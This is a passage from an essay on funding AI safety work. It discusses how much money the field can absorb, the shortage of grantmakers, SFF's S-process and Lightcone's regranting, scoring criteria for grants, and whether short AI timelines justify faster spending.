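The best evidence on the other side comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, a philanthropist who has given billions of dollars to charities with almost no conditions. In *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed organisations that received her gifts between 2020 and early 2024. They invited more than 1,900 organisations, and 813 replied. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

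Eighty-one percent of the recipients reported no challenges in receiving or using the money, and only 2% reported a major one, although many other funders had expected gifts this large to cause trouble. Fewer than 10% expected a lot of difficulty covering the costs of their new work once the money ran out. Half said the gift had made fundraising easier.

The study reports recipients' opinions of a gift from MacKenzie Scott, who might give again, and organisations that had struggled may have been less likely to answer. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which ran the study, had also received $10 million from Scott, but it paid for the research with other donors' money.

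Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also examined tax records, which are harder to dismiss. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at organisations of similar size, field and sources of income. But Scott's advisers had looked for charities with stable finances, experienced leaders and a record of results. Even without her gift, these organisations might well have grown faster than the comparison group.

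The study is weaker evidence about spending speed than people often assume, because most recipients didn't spend the money quickly. Charities that received a gift in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of it by mid-2024. Their median gift was $8 million and their median budget $9 million, so a typical charity in this group spent about $1.2 million of the gift a year, or 13% of its original budget, and kept the rest in reserve or invested it. This was sensible, since Scott had set no deadline, and it shows that good charities can look after a large gift, but not that they could have spent it all in a year.

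*AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026) overstates the evidence when it cites the study as proof that fears about absorbing money at this scale were unfounded. Countryman-Quiroz runs a charity that would like more funding. Fortune (2025) quotes the study's much more cautious statement that it could take decades to understand the gifts' effects.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes a more ambitious case in *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, which opened its series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* in July 2026. Part of its argument is that the world has handled such sums before. American foreign aid averaged about $75 billion a year from 2022 to 2024 before falling to $50 billion in 2025.

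Its main argument is that large organisations already exist to deliver programmes that work. Some charities spend at least $1 billion a year. Donors could also pay into World Bank trust funds, whose payments rose 42% to $26.6 billion in 2025. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, could spend $4 billion to $5 billion by 2030 on malaria vaccination alone. The International Rescue Committee thinks that, with $450 million a year, it could raise the number of children it treats annually for severe malnutrition from 600,000 to 10 million within five years.

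This is a persuasive case for the total, though several of the estimates come from the organisations that would receive the money. According to the article, a key constraint is the supply of people who can choose good programmes. Some of the growth would come from restoring programmes that recently lost funding, which should be easier than building new ones.

A later article in the series, the Center for Global Development's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*, is less optimistic about speed. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, thinks it could only double its spending in a year. The earlier article puts GiveDirectly's spending on international programmes at about $100 million in 2024 and quotes its claim that it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. The two estimates can both be right, because doubling every year would take spending to $1.6 billion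 in four years. But if a programme as simple as giving people cash needs about four years to grow that much, it would be surprising if most research fields could do it in one.

### How AI safety compares

AI safety has few programmes that anyone can simply repeat. Once a vaccine has passed its trials, another $100 million buys more doses, while the same amount for AI safety research pays mostly for work on new questions, some of which will lead nowhere. Introductory courses, tests of dangerous capabilities and data on AI progress are easier to expand. But a course that doubles its intake helps much less if its graduates can't find mentors or jobs.

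AI safety also lacks organisations as large as those in global development. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects its funders to give in 2026 has to be spread over the whole field, while a few of the charities in the Center for Global Development's plan each spend more than half that amount. Universities and think tanks could take some of the money because they already have payroll staff, offices and managers, but few have many people who can judge or lead AI safety research.

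The results of AI safety work are also hard to measure. The International Rescue Committee expects its cost of treating a malnourished child to fall from $67 to $44 as the organization grows, so a donor could notice if the money became less effective. An AI safety group can count its papers or report how often a model passes a test, but nobody can count the disasters the group prevented. A funder could therefore double its spending and take years to learn that the extra projects were much weaker.

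For the same reason, AI safety can make only limited use of one way around the limits of absorptive capacity. Staff at the Center for Global Development propose that donors promise to pay for inventions only if they work, including about $3.5 billion for drugs effective against many kinds of virus. A donor can promise that much before anyone has hired a scientist, but must be able to define success in advance. That might be possible for a secure chip or a better way to detect tampering with a model, but it is much harder for a method meant to keep a future AI system under human control.

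AI safety has one advantage over medical research during the NIH boom. It is so small compared with the technology industry that it could hire several hundred more engineers without noticeably raising engineers' pay. Matching their current pay would be expensive, but most of the money would bring in extra people. But few researchers already know the field well, and if every new organisation wants one of them as its director, their pay will rise and other groups will lose their leaders.

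Adler thought general plans to raise absorptive capacity were rarely useful and that it was better to find what limited each project. If a good research group is waiting for computers, a grant can solve the problem. But if the group's only experienced manager already supervises twelve people, money for ten more researchers may make things worse, so the first grant should pay for a second manager.

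## The shortage of grantmakers and ways around it

A funder will pay for a group to hire a second manager only if someone on the funder's staff notices that the group needs one. Staff at Coefficient Giving say that a shortage of people who can make such judgements now holds up most AI safety money.

### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would bring the total to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as a grantmaker and was about to join the Astralis Foundation, so he knew most of the field.

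By Manifund's count, funders gave about $570 million in 2025, or $9.5 million to $19 million per grantmaker. The $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would be $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker with no new hires. Funders have hired, but slowly. Hazell worked out from old copies of Coefficient's staff list that its programme staff for global catastrophic risks, which include AI, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. That is roughly 26% to 36% a year, while Manifund expects funding to more than triple in 2026.

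A large amount of money per grantmaker doesn't prove a shortage of grantmakers, because they could make bigger grants. In a comment on Muehlhauser's hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Marcus Abramovitch guessed that there were about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and about 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker, which doesn't seem like many.

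A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio wasn't very informative. Many of the team's grants bring new people into the field, so the number that matters is how many people could work on AI safety if someone funded them. This is fair, but nobody knows that number, and Abramovitch said some people would put it at nearly everyone on Earth. He also thought that if the shortage was of good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

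Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the disagreement depends on the supply of money and strong applicants. If both are plentiful, a funder can set a lowish bar and doesn't need many grantmakers, though it may want some to catch harmful projects. Scher thought Coefficient had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, so hiring grantmakers would make sense mainly if they could create good projects by finding founders for them. He wanted much more evidence that they can. Muehlhauser says this approach has had strong success so far, but his post gives no success rate.

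### The argument under the hiring post

In a job advertisement posted in May 2026, Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

A new hire would handle those sums, but the value the hire adds is much smaller. If the $30 million would otherwise go out a year later, and the delay would make it a fifth less useful, the hire adds the equivalent of $6 million. That would still be an excellent return on one salary, if the grants are good.

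The most popular reply came from Scott Alexander, a part-time SFF evaluator who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He named five organisations that he said could do some good with an extra $10 million each: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the dangers of AI models; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He called the list a quick proof of concept.

Alexander then pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these, and that some of them don't have long experience in AI safety. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

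Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but listed several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue for an investigation.
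- Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news hasn't spread.

Of the explanations Muehlhauser gives, only the queue and the infrequent checks are reasons to hire more grantmakers. An organisation that wants other funders doesn't need more staff at Coefficient, and one that falls below the funding bar would still fall below it after a longer investigation. So his answer explains why the five groups might lack money, but it supports his claim about grantmakers less than it seems to.

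Muehlhauser's better argument was that he expected most of the working time his team gained to go into strategy and active grantmaking, while nearly all of SFF's grants, as far as he knew, respond to applications. This answers Alexander's dilemma, because a part-time evaluator may be able to choose among existing groups but have no time to create a new one. Muehlhauser also said he knew things about some SFF grantees that made him doubt them, and another commenter sensibly suggested that he tell SFF.

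SFF's own figures suggest that Alexander's example is smaller than it sounds. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes four of his five groups:

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depended on raising money elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Tarbell | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 |

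Together the groups got about $2.75 million, far less than $10 million each. SFF had limited money to give, so this doesn't show that the groups couldn't have used more. But SFF's record is evidence about part-time evaluators choosing fairly small grants, not about whether they could safely hand out $50 million.

They seem to work quickly. Twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million in that round. If each worked full-time for one to two months, which is probably an overestimate, they recommended between $17 million and $34 million per person-year. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct about as much in a year.

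Coefficient extended the deadline for its hiring round because of "insufficient applications" and then received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted. The commenter took this as proof that the shortage was imaginary. Muehlhauser had explained earlier in the thread that his team doesn't hire anyone below a high bar for fit, partly because managers' time is scarce, and often ends a round with fewer hires than planned. Hazell gave another reason for caution in hiring, which is that busy managers can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement about a large sum, whereas they can review a researcher's paper before publication. But he also thought Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

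Funders who are recruiting have an interest in saying that grantmakers are scarce, because a job sounds more attractive if hardly anyone can do it and millions of dollars depend on it. Scher also said that nearly every organisation thinks it needs more staff. But funders know their own queues of proposals better than outsiders do. Hazell's account of plausible proposals that waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them is believable. It describes a real shortage, though it is less clear whether hiring is the best remedy.

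Alexander has had the same problem with his own grants programme. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he says he funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because he couldn't examine them in enough depth.

### Ranking projects with the S-process

SFF's answer is to borrow the judgement of people who have other jobs. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", lets several evaluators and donors combine their opinions without having to agree. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure launched in July 2026, uses a version of it. The main steps are:

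1. Applicants submit their plans and budgets.
2. Each evaluator says how valuable the next dollar would be to each project. The first $100,000 might let a group hire its director and be worth a lot, while the next $100,000 is worth much less. This gives a funding order, from the best use of money to the worst.
3. Each donor does the same for the evaluators, deciding how much money to route through one before another becomes a better choice.
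4. Software simulates where the money would go. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), its algorithm lets the evaluators take turns, each giving money to whatever they value most at that point.
5. The donors look at the result, read the evaluators' reasoning, and change their minds if they want to. Only then do they commit.

When evaluators on Lightcone Commons want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose a donor routes $600,000 through Alice and $400,000 through Bob. Alice's first choice is an auditing group that needs $400,000, her second is a training course that needs $300,000, and her third is a university laboratory. Bob's first choice is the same course, and his second is a policy group.

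| Project | From Alice's budget | From Bob's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing group | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Training course | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Policy group | $0 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| University laboratory | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

If Alice guesses that Bob will pay for the course anyway, she can cheat by leaving it off her list and giving the laboratory $200,000. Bob then pays for the whole course and has only $100,000 left for the policy group, so Alice has moved $180,000 from Bob's second choice to her own third choice. Habryka told Chen in a recorded conversation that this is one reason the donor should move last. A donor who reads Alice's notes may see that she praised the course and then didn't rank it, and can send less money through her, but this only works if the donor pays attention.

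The process takes little of each evaluator's time. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round. He had confirmed seven evaluators for the first round, including himself, and expected it to distribute about $20 million. If each evaluator spends 50 hours, that is roughly $57,000 in grants per hour of evaluation, compared with $15,000 per hour for a full-time grantmaker who moves $30 million in 2,000 hours. Habryka warns that many evaluators will spend much longer than the minimum, so the real gap is probably smaller.

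Donors save time too when they choose evaluators rather than projects. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a donor who has to work out which evaluators to trust, and 50 hours for one who wants to choose the projects directly.

The process gives up depth, since an evaluator who spends 50 hours on 300 applications has ten minutes for each. SFF has asked its evaluators to familiarise themselves with every application. Habryka thinks this wastes effort, and Lightcone lets its evaluators stick to subjects they know. Lightcone's staff also rate and label applications before the evaluators see them, and Lightcone gives evaluators AI tools. Specialising makes each judgement better informed, but an unusual project may get a serious reading from only one person, or from nobody.

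Pay is another weakness, because an evaluator who tells donors to keep their money when the applications are poor earns nothing. Lightcone's evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through their recommendations, on top of the grants, and the platform takes another 3%. On $20 million, the evaluators would share $400,000, which is cheap for so much work.

Evaluators who know the field well often work in it, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave few informed evaluators. For example, Nate Soares was an evaluator in SFF's 2025 round, which recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he is president. Nearly all of that came from evaluators in a different track.

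SFF has also been slow and awkward for applicants. Habryka complained to Chen that it runs one main round a year and makes people enter the same answers in several places. Chen, who had recently applied, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen, though he liked that SFF's grants come with few restrictions. Habryka helped build the S-process and was about to launch a rival to SFF, so he had reasons to stress SFF's faults. He asked applicants to his own first round to wait at least two months for a decision, and he hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

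### Regranting

Projects that can't wait for a funding round can turn to a regrantor, who can grant a donor's money without anyone else's approval. The donor has to judge one person instead of many projects. The FTX Future Fund did this on a large scale, and Manifund has built a platform where regrantors can choose among publicly listed projects. Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab*, which is not a very reliable source, reports that Manifund's regranting budgets are $50,000 to $400,000 and that grants take less than a week.

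SFF and Lightcone combine regranting with their slower rounds. At Lightcone, a regrantor might pay a project $10,000 straight away. If the next round awards that project $50,000, $10,000 of it goes back into the regrantor's budget and the project gets the rest. If the round awards it nothing, the regrantor doesn't get the $10,000 back. Regrantors whose choices don't convince the evaluators will therefore run out of money unless a donor gives them more, while the others can keep making grants.

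This rewards agreement with the evaluators, who may be wrong. Habryka encourages donors to give bigger budgets to people whose grants turn out well, but it may take years to find out which grants did.

Regranting also changes which mistakes funders make. If ten regrantors consider the same harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them funds it. If each has a 20% chance of appreciating a good but strange project, the chance that at least one funds it is 89%. Funders should therefore want more regrantors if they worry most about missing good ideas, and somebody with a veto if they worry most about doing harm. Lightcone doesn't let donors or evaluators block each other's grants.

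Someone with a veto can also slow down good work. Habryka said that in 2026 SFF stopped its regrantors from making quick grants to advocacy organisations. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in grants and affected about 25 groups, many of which had counted on the money.

Regranting also favors people whom regrantors know or can easily check, so an applicant without friends in the field may do worse than in an open call. A donor can reduce this bias by choosing regrantors from different countries and professions, but finding and judging them also takes time.

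### Larger grants and shared advisers

The simplest way to need fewer grantmakers is to make each grant bigger or longer. A grantmaker who renews grants to 20 groups every year has to do 20 investigations a year. Two-year grants would cut that to ten, leaving time to investigate ten new projects. Groups would also spend less time asking for money and could offer their staff longer contracts.

A funder that makes longer grants can't change its mind as easily. If a group is doing badly after six months, an annual grant has six months left to run and a two-year grant has eighteen. The funder could pay for the second year only if the group meets agreed goals, but then someone has to check whether it has met them. Larger grants also tend to go to organisations that are already large. A grantmaker who considers only requests above $1 million can't help a researcher who needs $19,000.

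Coefficient could probably save time on groups it knows well. For example, it could approve a second sum in advance, which a good grantee could draw on after hiring a manager. This would deal with Muehlhauser's complaint about rechecking grantees every few months. Abramovitch thought renewals for well-known groups such as MATS and Redwood should need little more than a look at their plans. The Coefficient grantmaker who answered him said some renewals are already very quick, but others benefit from more attention because grantmakers help with strategy, introductions and key hires. That help may well be valuable, but unlike deciding whether to fund a group, it is optional, so a funder with a long queue should probably do less of it.

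Funders can also investigate grants less. Hazell's impression in June 2026 was that AI safety funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Coefficient has also sped up its approvals.

Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy save work by sharing their research among many donors. If ten rich donors each hired someone to study the same 30 organisations, they would duplicate work across 300 investigations, whereas one adviser could do 30 and send the results to all ten. Muehlhauser says Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders as well as Good Ventures.

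The saving is smaller if donors often reject the grants recommended to them. A commenter on Muehlhauser's thread *lukeprog's quick takes* recalled him saying that outside funders reject most of the grants Coefficient refers to them. If they reject 60%, for example, an adviser has to recommend 25 grants to get ten funded.

Donors also have to trust the adviser. Habryka told Chen that rich people struggle to find anyone they would trust with most of their wealth, so they often rely on old friends who may know little about the subject. He wasn't optimistic that Longview could build enough trust with its donors, and he wanted a system that would let donors see the reasoning and the likely grants before paying. He went on to sell such a system, but the problem he describes is real. An adviser who depends on donors' goodwill may also avoid recommending anything that would embarrass them.

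### When most of the money comes from one donor

Hiring more people at Coefficient would do little to reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures. In January 2025, Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. If Good Ventures turns down one of these organisations, it may have to shut down, even if the decision was narrow.

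Some of those decisions have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Todd noted that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and organisations tied to the rationalist community, an online movement interested in clear thinking and AI risk. Good Ventures is entitled to its preferences, but they affect which organisations people try to start. As the commenter in Muehlhauser's thread pointed out, founders have little reason to start a right-of-centre group if Good Ventures is reluctant to fund one and other donors turn down most of what Coefficient sends them.

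Coefficient agrees that the field needs more funders. It estimates that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar, because other donors can pay for things that Good Ventures won't. Coefficient wants those donors to take its advice, which may bias the estimate, but it makes sense that the best unfunded projects would be the ones the largest donor avoids.

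An organisation with several funders can still depend on its major backers. The research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in its 2025 round, about 3% of the total. That support is useful, but it couldn't replace a major backer that left.

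The S-process is a partial remedy because it can separate a donor's money from the donor's usual advisers. Moskovitz tentatively planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round, alongside $10 million from Tallinn that depended on others matching it. Moskovitz's money may then reach groups that Coefficient's staff would reject. He can still withdraw before any round is final, so Lightcone gives applicants a second opinion without adding a new source of money.

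### Judging grants without a scorecard

Jason Green-Lowe argued in June 2025 that the largest funders were judging AI governance grants by instinct. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Coefficient, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic had all declined to fund the group, and it had run out of money to pay staff. This gave him an obvious reason to think their methods were bad, but he also had experience that they mostly lacked.

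Green-Lowe had helped about 30 American counties choose which homelessness services to fund over five years. Applicants could read the scoring rules in advance, and everyone could see the final scores. A housing programme got up to eight points for providing the homes it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. When Green-Lowe looked through the careers of AI safety grantmakers, he found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism.

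The rejections Green-Lowe's group received contained no scores. Coefficient praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and said its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. Longview said it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. An SFF evaluator admitted that they weren't a Washington insider and relied mainly on people who were. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected, he might have changed his plans or never taken the job, which could have saved donors $2 million.

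Green-Lowe acknowledges that Coefficient publishes six criteria for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness. The ARM Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, describes similar ones in *Our grantmaking process*, starting with whether applicants can explain how their work would reduce the risk. But Green-Lowe couldn't find any statement of how much each criterion counts or what a good score would look like.

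The LTFF's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, but each manager decided what deserved a 3. One of them explained in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that he usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the new project cost three times as much, he asked himself whether it would be better to fund three of those marginal grants instead. This is a sensible way to judge applications, though applicants can't learn much from it.

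Green-Lowe also reports how some grantmakers responded. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe gave counterexamples. Another had once suggested measuring how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had since concluded that this was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement. A third worried that people would chase the score, with lobbyists arranging hundreds of useless meetings with Congress if a funder gave points for them.

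Green-Lowe's answer to the last worry was to score the quality of meetings as well, and to let grantmakers overrule the total if they write down why. This is reasonable for lobbying, training courses and other work with visible results, but much less convincing for early research. A points system for a new theory of how AI systems form goals would mostly reward whatever is easy to count, such as papers. The lack of a scorecard also doesn't show that the funders were wrong about his group, since they may have judged it correctly and explained their decision badly.

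Detailed scoring would take up the time of grantmakers, who are supposed to be scarce. Green-Lowe estimated that about $600,000 a year would pay for a couple of staff to design and explain the rules at Coefficient, which was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone. The rules might also save time by discouraging hopeless applications and making it easier to use outsiders. In his homelessness work, panels of independent judges scored the criteria that nobody could measure directly, and he averaged their scores. An AI safety funder could try the same with former congressional staff who know lobbying well but have never made a grant.

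## The argument that short timelines cannot be acted on by spending faster

Outside judges, larger grants and faster approvals would help funders pay out more money. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years may still doubt that the field could use the money in time. If the field couldn't, perhaps that funder should spend at about the same rate as one who expects transformative AI in twenty years.

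### The argument in four steps

The argument goes like this:

1. If transformative AI is near, money for AI safety helps mainly before it arrives.
2. In any one year, the field can use only so much money above the funding bar.
3. Funders can't raise that capacity much in the time left.
4. So believing in short timelines should hardly change how fast a funder spends.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. People have defended its premises separately, often to support a different conclusion, but nobody seems to have defended all four steps together.

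The first premise is popular with people who want faster spending. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in a debate published by Asterisk that the case for giving now is much stronger if AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, because fewer causes may need charity afterwards. Tristan Cook, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the most likely result of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, is that humans lose control or die out. He guesses that money won't be much use by then, so he thinks donors should give more aggressively.

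*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money to improve AI safety* supports the second premise. It argues that turning money into useful safety work isn't straightforward, because many projects still need a good founder or good researchers.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the closest thing to a published statement of the second and third premises together. Forethought expects that if AI took over all AI research by the end of 2027, people would be scarcer than money, and donors would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars because there would be so little time to start projects or train researchers.

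Forethought still treats timelines as relevant to spending. It thinks people who can do useful work immediately should concentrate on the 2027 case, while funders probably have more influence if the automation of AI research comes around 2035. It calls the piece a rough note and isn't very confident in it.

Other people favor slow spending for unrelated reasons. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* recommends starting with a few million dollars at most, because its author doubts that AGI is near and expects people to understand the danger better later. This is a disagreement about timelines, so it gives no reason to spend slowly to someone who already accepts short ones.

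### A $10 billion fund

Suppose a fund has $10 billion and is the field's only funder. The field can use $1 billion above the bar this year. Ignoring investment returns, the amount the fund can spend well before transformative AI arrives depends on how fast the field's capacity grows:

| Time until transformative AI | Capacity stays the same | Capacity grows 50% a year | Capacity doubles every year |
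|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $4.75 billion | $7 billion |
| 4 years | $4 billion | $8.1 billion | All $10 billion |
| 5 years | $5 billion | All $10 billion | All $10 billion |

With three years left, $3 billion goes unused even if capacity doubles every year. By the fifth year, capacity no longer limits spending, even at the slower rate of growth. The argument is therefore strong for someone who expects transformative AI in two or three years and weak for someone who expects it in six, though people commonly call both timelines short.

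The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the funder already spends as much as the field can use. Suppose the fund had been planning to give away 4% of its money a year, or $400 million, and then became convinced that AI was three years away. It should immediately raise its spending to the $1 billion the field can use. That limit is a reason not to spend $3 billion this year, but it doesn't justify staying at $400 million. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a formal model of optimal spending and tentatively recommends spending between 5% and 35% of capital a year, depending largely on timelines and on how hard the problem is.

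Most funders are also unsure when AI will arrive. If ours thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, and capacity grows 50% a year, it has $5.25 billion that it can't use well within three years. It loses nothing in the three-year case by setting that money aside for the ten-year case. So it should spend up to the field's limit now and plan the rest of its spending as though AI will come later. This seems more sensible than either spending everything now or changing nothing.

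Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power seems more likely in the earlier case. Our fund can use less than half its money in three years and all of it in ten. If both cases are equally likely, each dollar would have to reduce the risk of takeover about three times as much in the short case for the fund to do as much good in both. This might be true, since few others are working on the problem, but a funder shouldn't take it for granted.

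### What money can do during and after the transition

Some work that starts before AI arrives can still be useful afterward, which weakens the premise that money helps mainly before then. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI agents could finish research that humans begin now. But someone has to assign the agents that research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't pursue it, so researchers need to build credibility in advance.

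Stockpiles of masks and vaccines are another example. They take a long time to build, and an AI that is very good at software may not help much in a factory. A funder who expects dangerous AI in three years has a good reason to start building them immediately, even if most of the benefit comes later.

Money that funders don't spend now may also be useful later. In February 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking for technical AI safety, talked to 80,000 Hours about "crunch time", her term for a period when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research but humans can still control it. She said that more than 80% of Coefficient's grant money paid for salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go on access to AI models or on renting chips to run them. She was open to the idea that Coefficient should have billions of dollars ready for crunch time.

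Cotra's plan to buy AI labour during crunch time works only if that period lasts long enough, perhaps six months or a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, nobody would have time to spend the money. An ordinary Coefficient grant takes two to six months, which could use up half of a one-year window or all of a six-month one. Cotra also pointed out that a grant traditionally began with a fairly junior person persuading a manager, who persuaded someone more senior. Nobody would want to decide on a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour that way. Coefficient has since simplified its approvals, but a funder that plans to spend billions in a few months should decide beforehand who can approve the spending and what would count as a signal to start.

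*"Endgame safety" for AGI* accepts that some safety research will only be possible near the end, but says plenty of useful problems can be worked on now. It compares rushing to the endgame with putting every safety researcher into hibernation for several years. This is a good argument against leaving researchers idle, but a weaker one against holding money, because unspent money can still be used later and a researcher's lost time can't be recovered.

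### Whether the bar should fall near a deadline

The premise that a field can use only so much money depends on a fixed standard for what gets funded, but funders have less reason to hold out for better projects as the time for them runs out.

Suppose a saved dollar would do V units of good next year if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and R units if it has. If p is the chance that AI arrives first, the funder should accept any project today that does more good per dollar than:

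Bar = (1 − p) × V + p × R

If V is 8, the bar changes like this:

| Chance that AI arrives first | Bar if leftover money is worthless | Bar if leftover money is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

So a funder with very short timelines should accept projects it would once have rejected, which increases the amount of money the field can use. That amount might rise from the $1 billion in the example to $1.5 billion or $2 billion with no change in the number of researchers.

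How far a funder should lower its bar depends on what else it could do with the money. A fund that can support only AI safety, and can't use its money afterwards, should lower its bar a lot. Coefficient can put leftover money into global health and save lives this year, so it has less reason to fund a very weak AI safety project.

The main reply is that weak projects can do harm. Suppose a new group would do 2 units of good, but its best recruit would have done 5 units at her old job. The grant then causes a net loss of 3 units, even before counting the money spent. A project can also damage the field's reputation or spread a bad idea. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* guesses that a public campaign about AI safety could use up to $500 million a year, but that one the size of Coca-Cola's advertising, about $4 billion, would backfire.

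This reply is right about projects that need scarce people, but it doesn't justify keeping the old bar for everything. Near a deadline, money becomes less valuable relative to experienced people's time. For example, two projects might each need the same five researchers. One costs $1 million and does 10 units of good, while the other costs $20 million, mostly for computing power, and does 15. A funder short of money should choose the cheaper project and spend the other $19 million elsewhere, but a funder with billions it can't otherwise use in time should choose the more expensive one, because the same researchers would do more good.

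Funders should therefore accept less good per dollar, but not less good per experienced researcher. A lower bar makes the most sense for grants that mainly buy equipment or save existing staff time, and the least sense for new groups that would have to recruit from existing ones.

### Building capacity before time runs out

Much of the capacity to use funding comes from earlier spending, and the premise that capacity can't grow much in the time left doesn't account for this. A group that hires a second manager this year can take on more people next year.

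*We need unhobbled donors* argues for giving early on these grounds. Its author thinks organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and journalists, and new researchers need time to learn the field before they can do useful work. Money that arrives in 2028 can't make up for that lost time. The author works in AI safety communications, policy and field-building, and so has an interest in donors funding that work, but it's hard to see how an organisation could build a track record in three months when that normally takes two years.

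The post advises early donors to create new organisations rather than enlarge old ones, because the big funders who come later will at first choose from those that already exist. It also suggests ways to bring money forward. Anthropic employees could borrow against future donations, or one donor could give to AI safety now in exchange for another's promise to support a different cause later.

One reply is that three years isn't long, given how slowly newcomers become mentors. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. To double its capacity every year, the field would therefore have to rely mostly on people who are already trained.

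High enough pay might attract more of them. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* describes, in what it calls the most extremely optimistic case, paying 50 exceptional people $100 million a year each and 200 less senior people $10 million each. That total of $7 billion a year could use up the $5.25 billion left over in our example in nine months.

But the field would get only 250 people, at an average of $28 million each. The author also has doubts, because the best employees of AI companies already have plenty of money, many are loyal to their employers, and people who enjoy making AI more capable might not be good at making it safe. The plan shows how easily a field can absorb money if nobody checks how much good the last dollar does. Its author says the ideas on the list aren't amazing and that much better donation opportunities existed when it was published.

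Buying protective masks, another item on the list, would have fewer staffing problems because it needs factories and warehouses rather than alignment researchers. Three masks for everyone in the United States, at $3 each, would cost about $3 billion and could reduce deaths from a biological weapon designed with AI's help. Whether masks belong in an AI safety budget is debatable, but a funder who can't find enough research to pay for should at least compare them with research.

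Politics could also absorb a lot of money, though legal limits make it harder to spend. *We need unhobbled donors* explains that most AI safety money comes from tax-deductible gifts, which charities can use only to a limited extent for lobbying, and that direct donations to a campaign are capped at $7,000 per donor. Because the cap applies to each donor, having more donors would help even if they brought less money in total.

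### Computing power and AI labour

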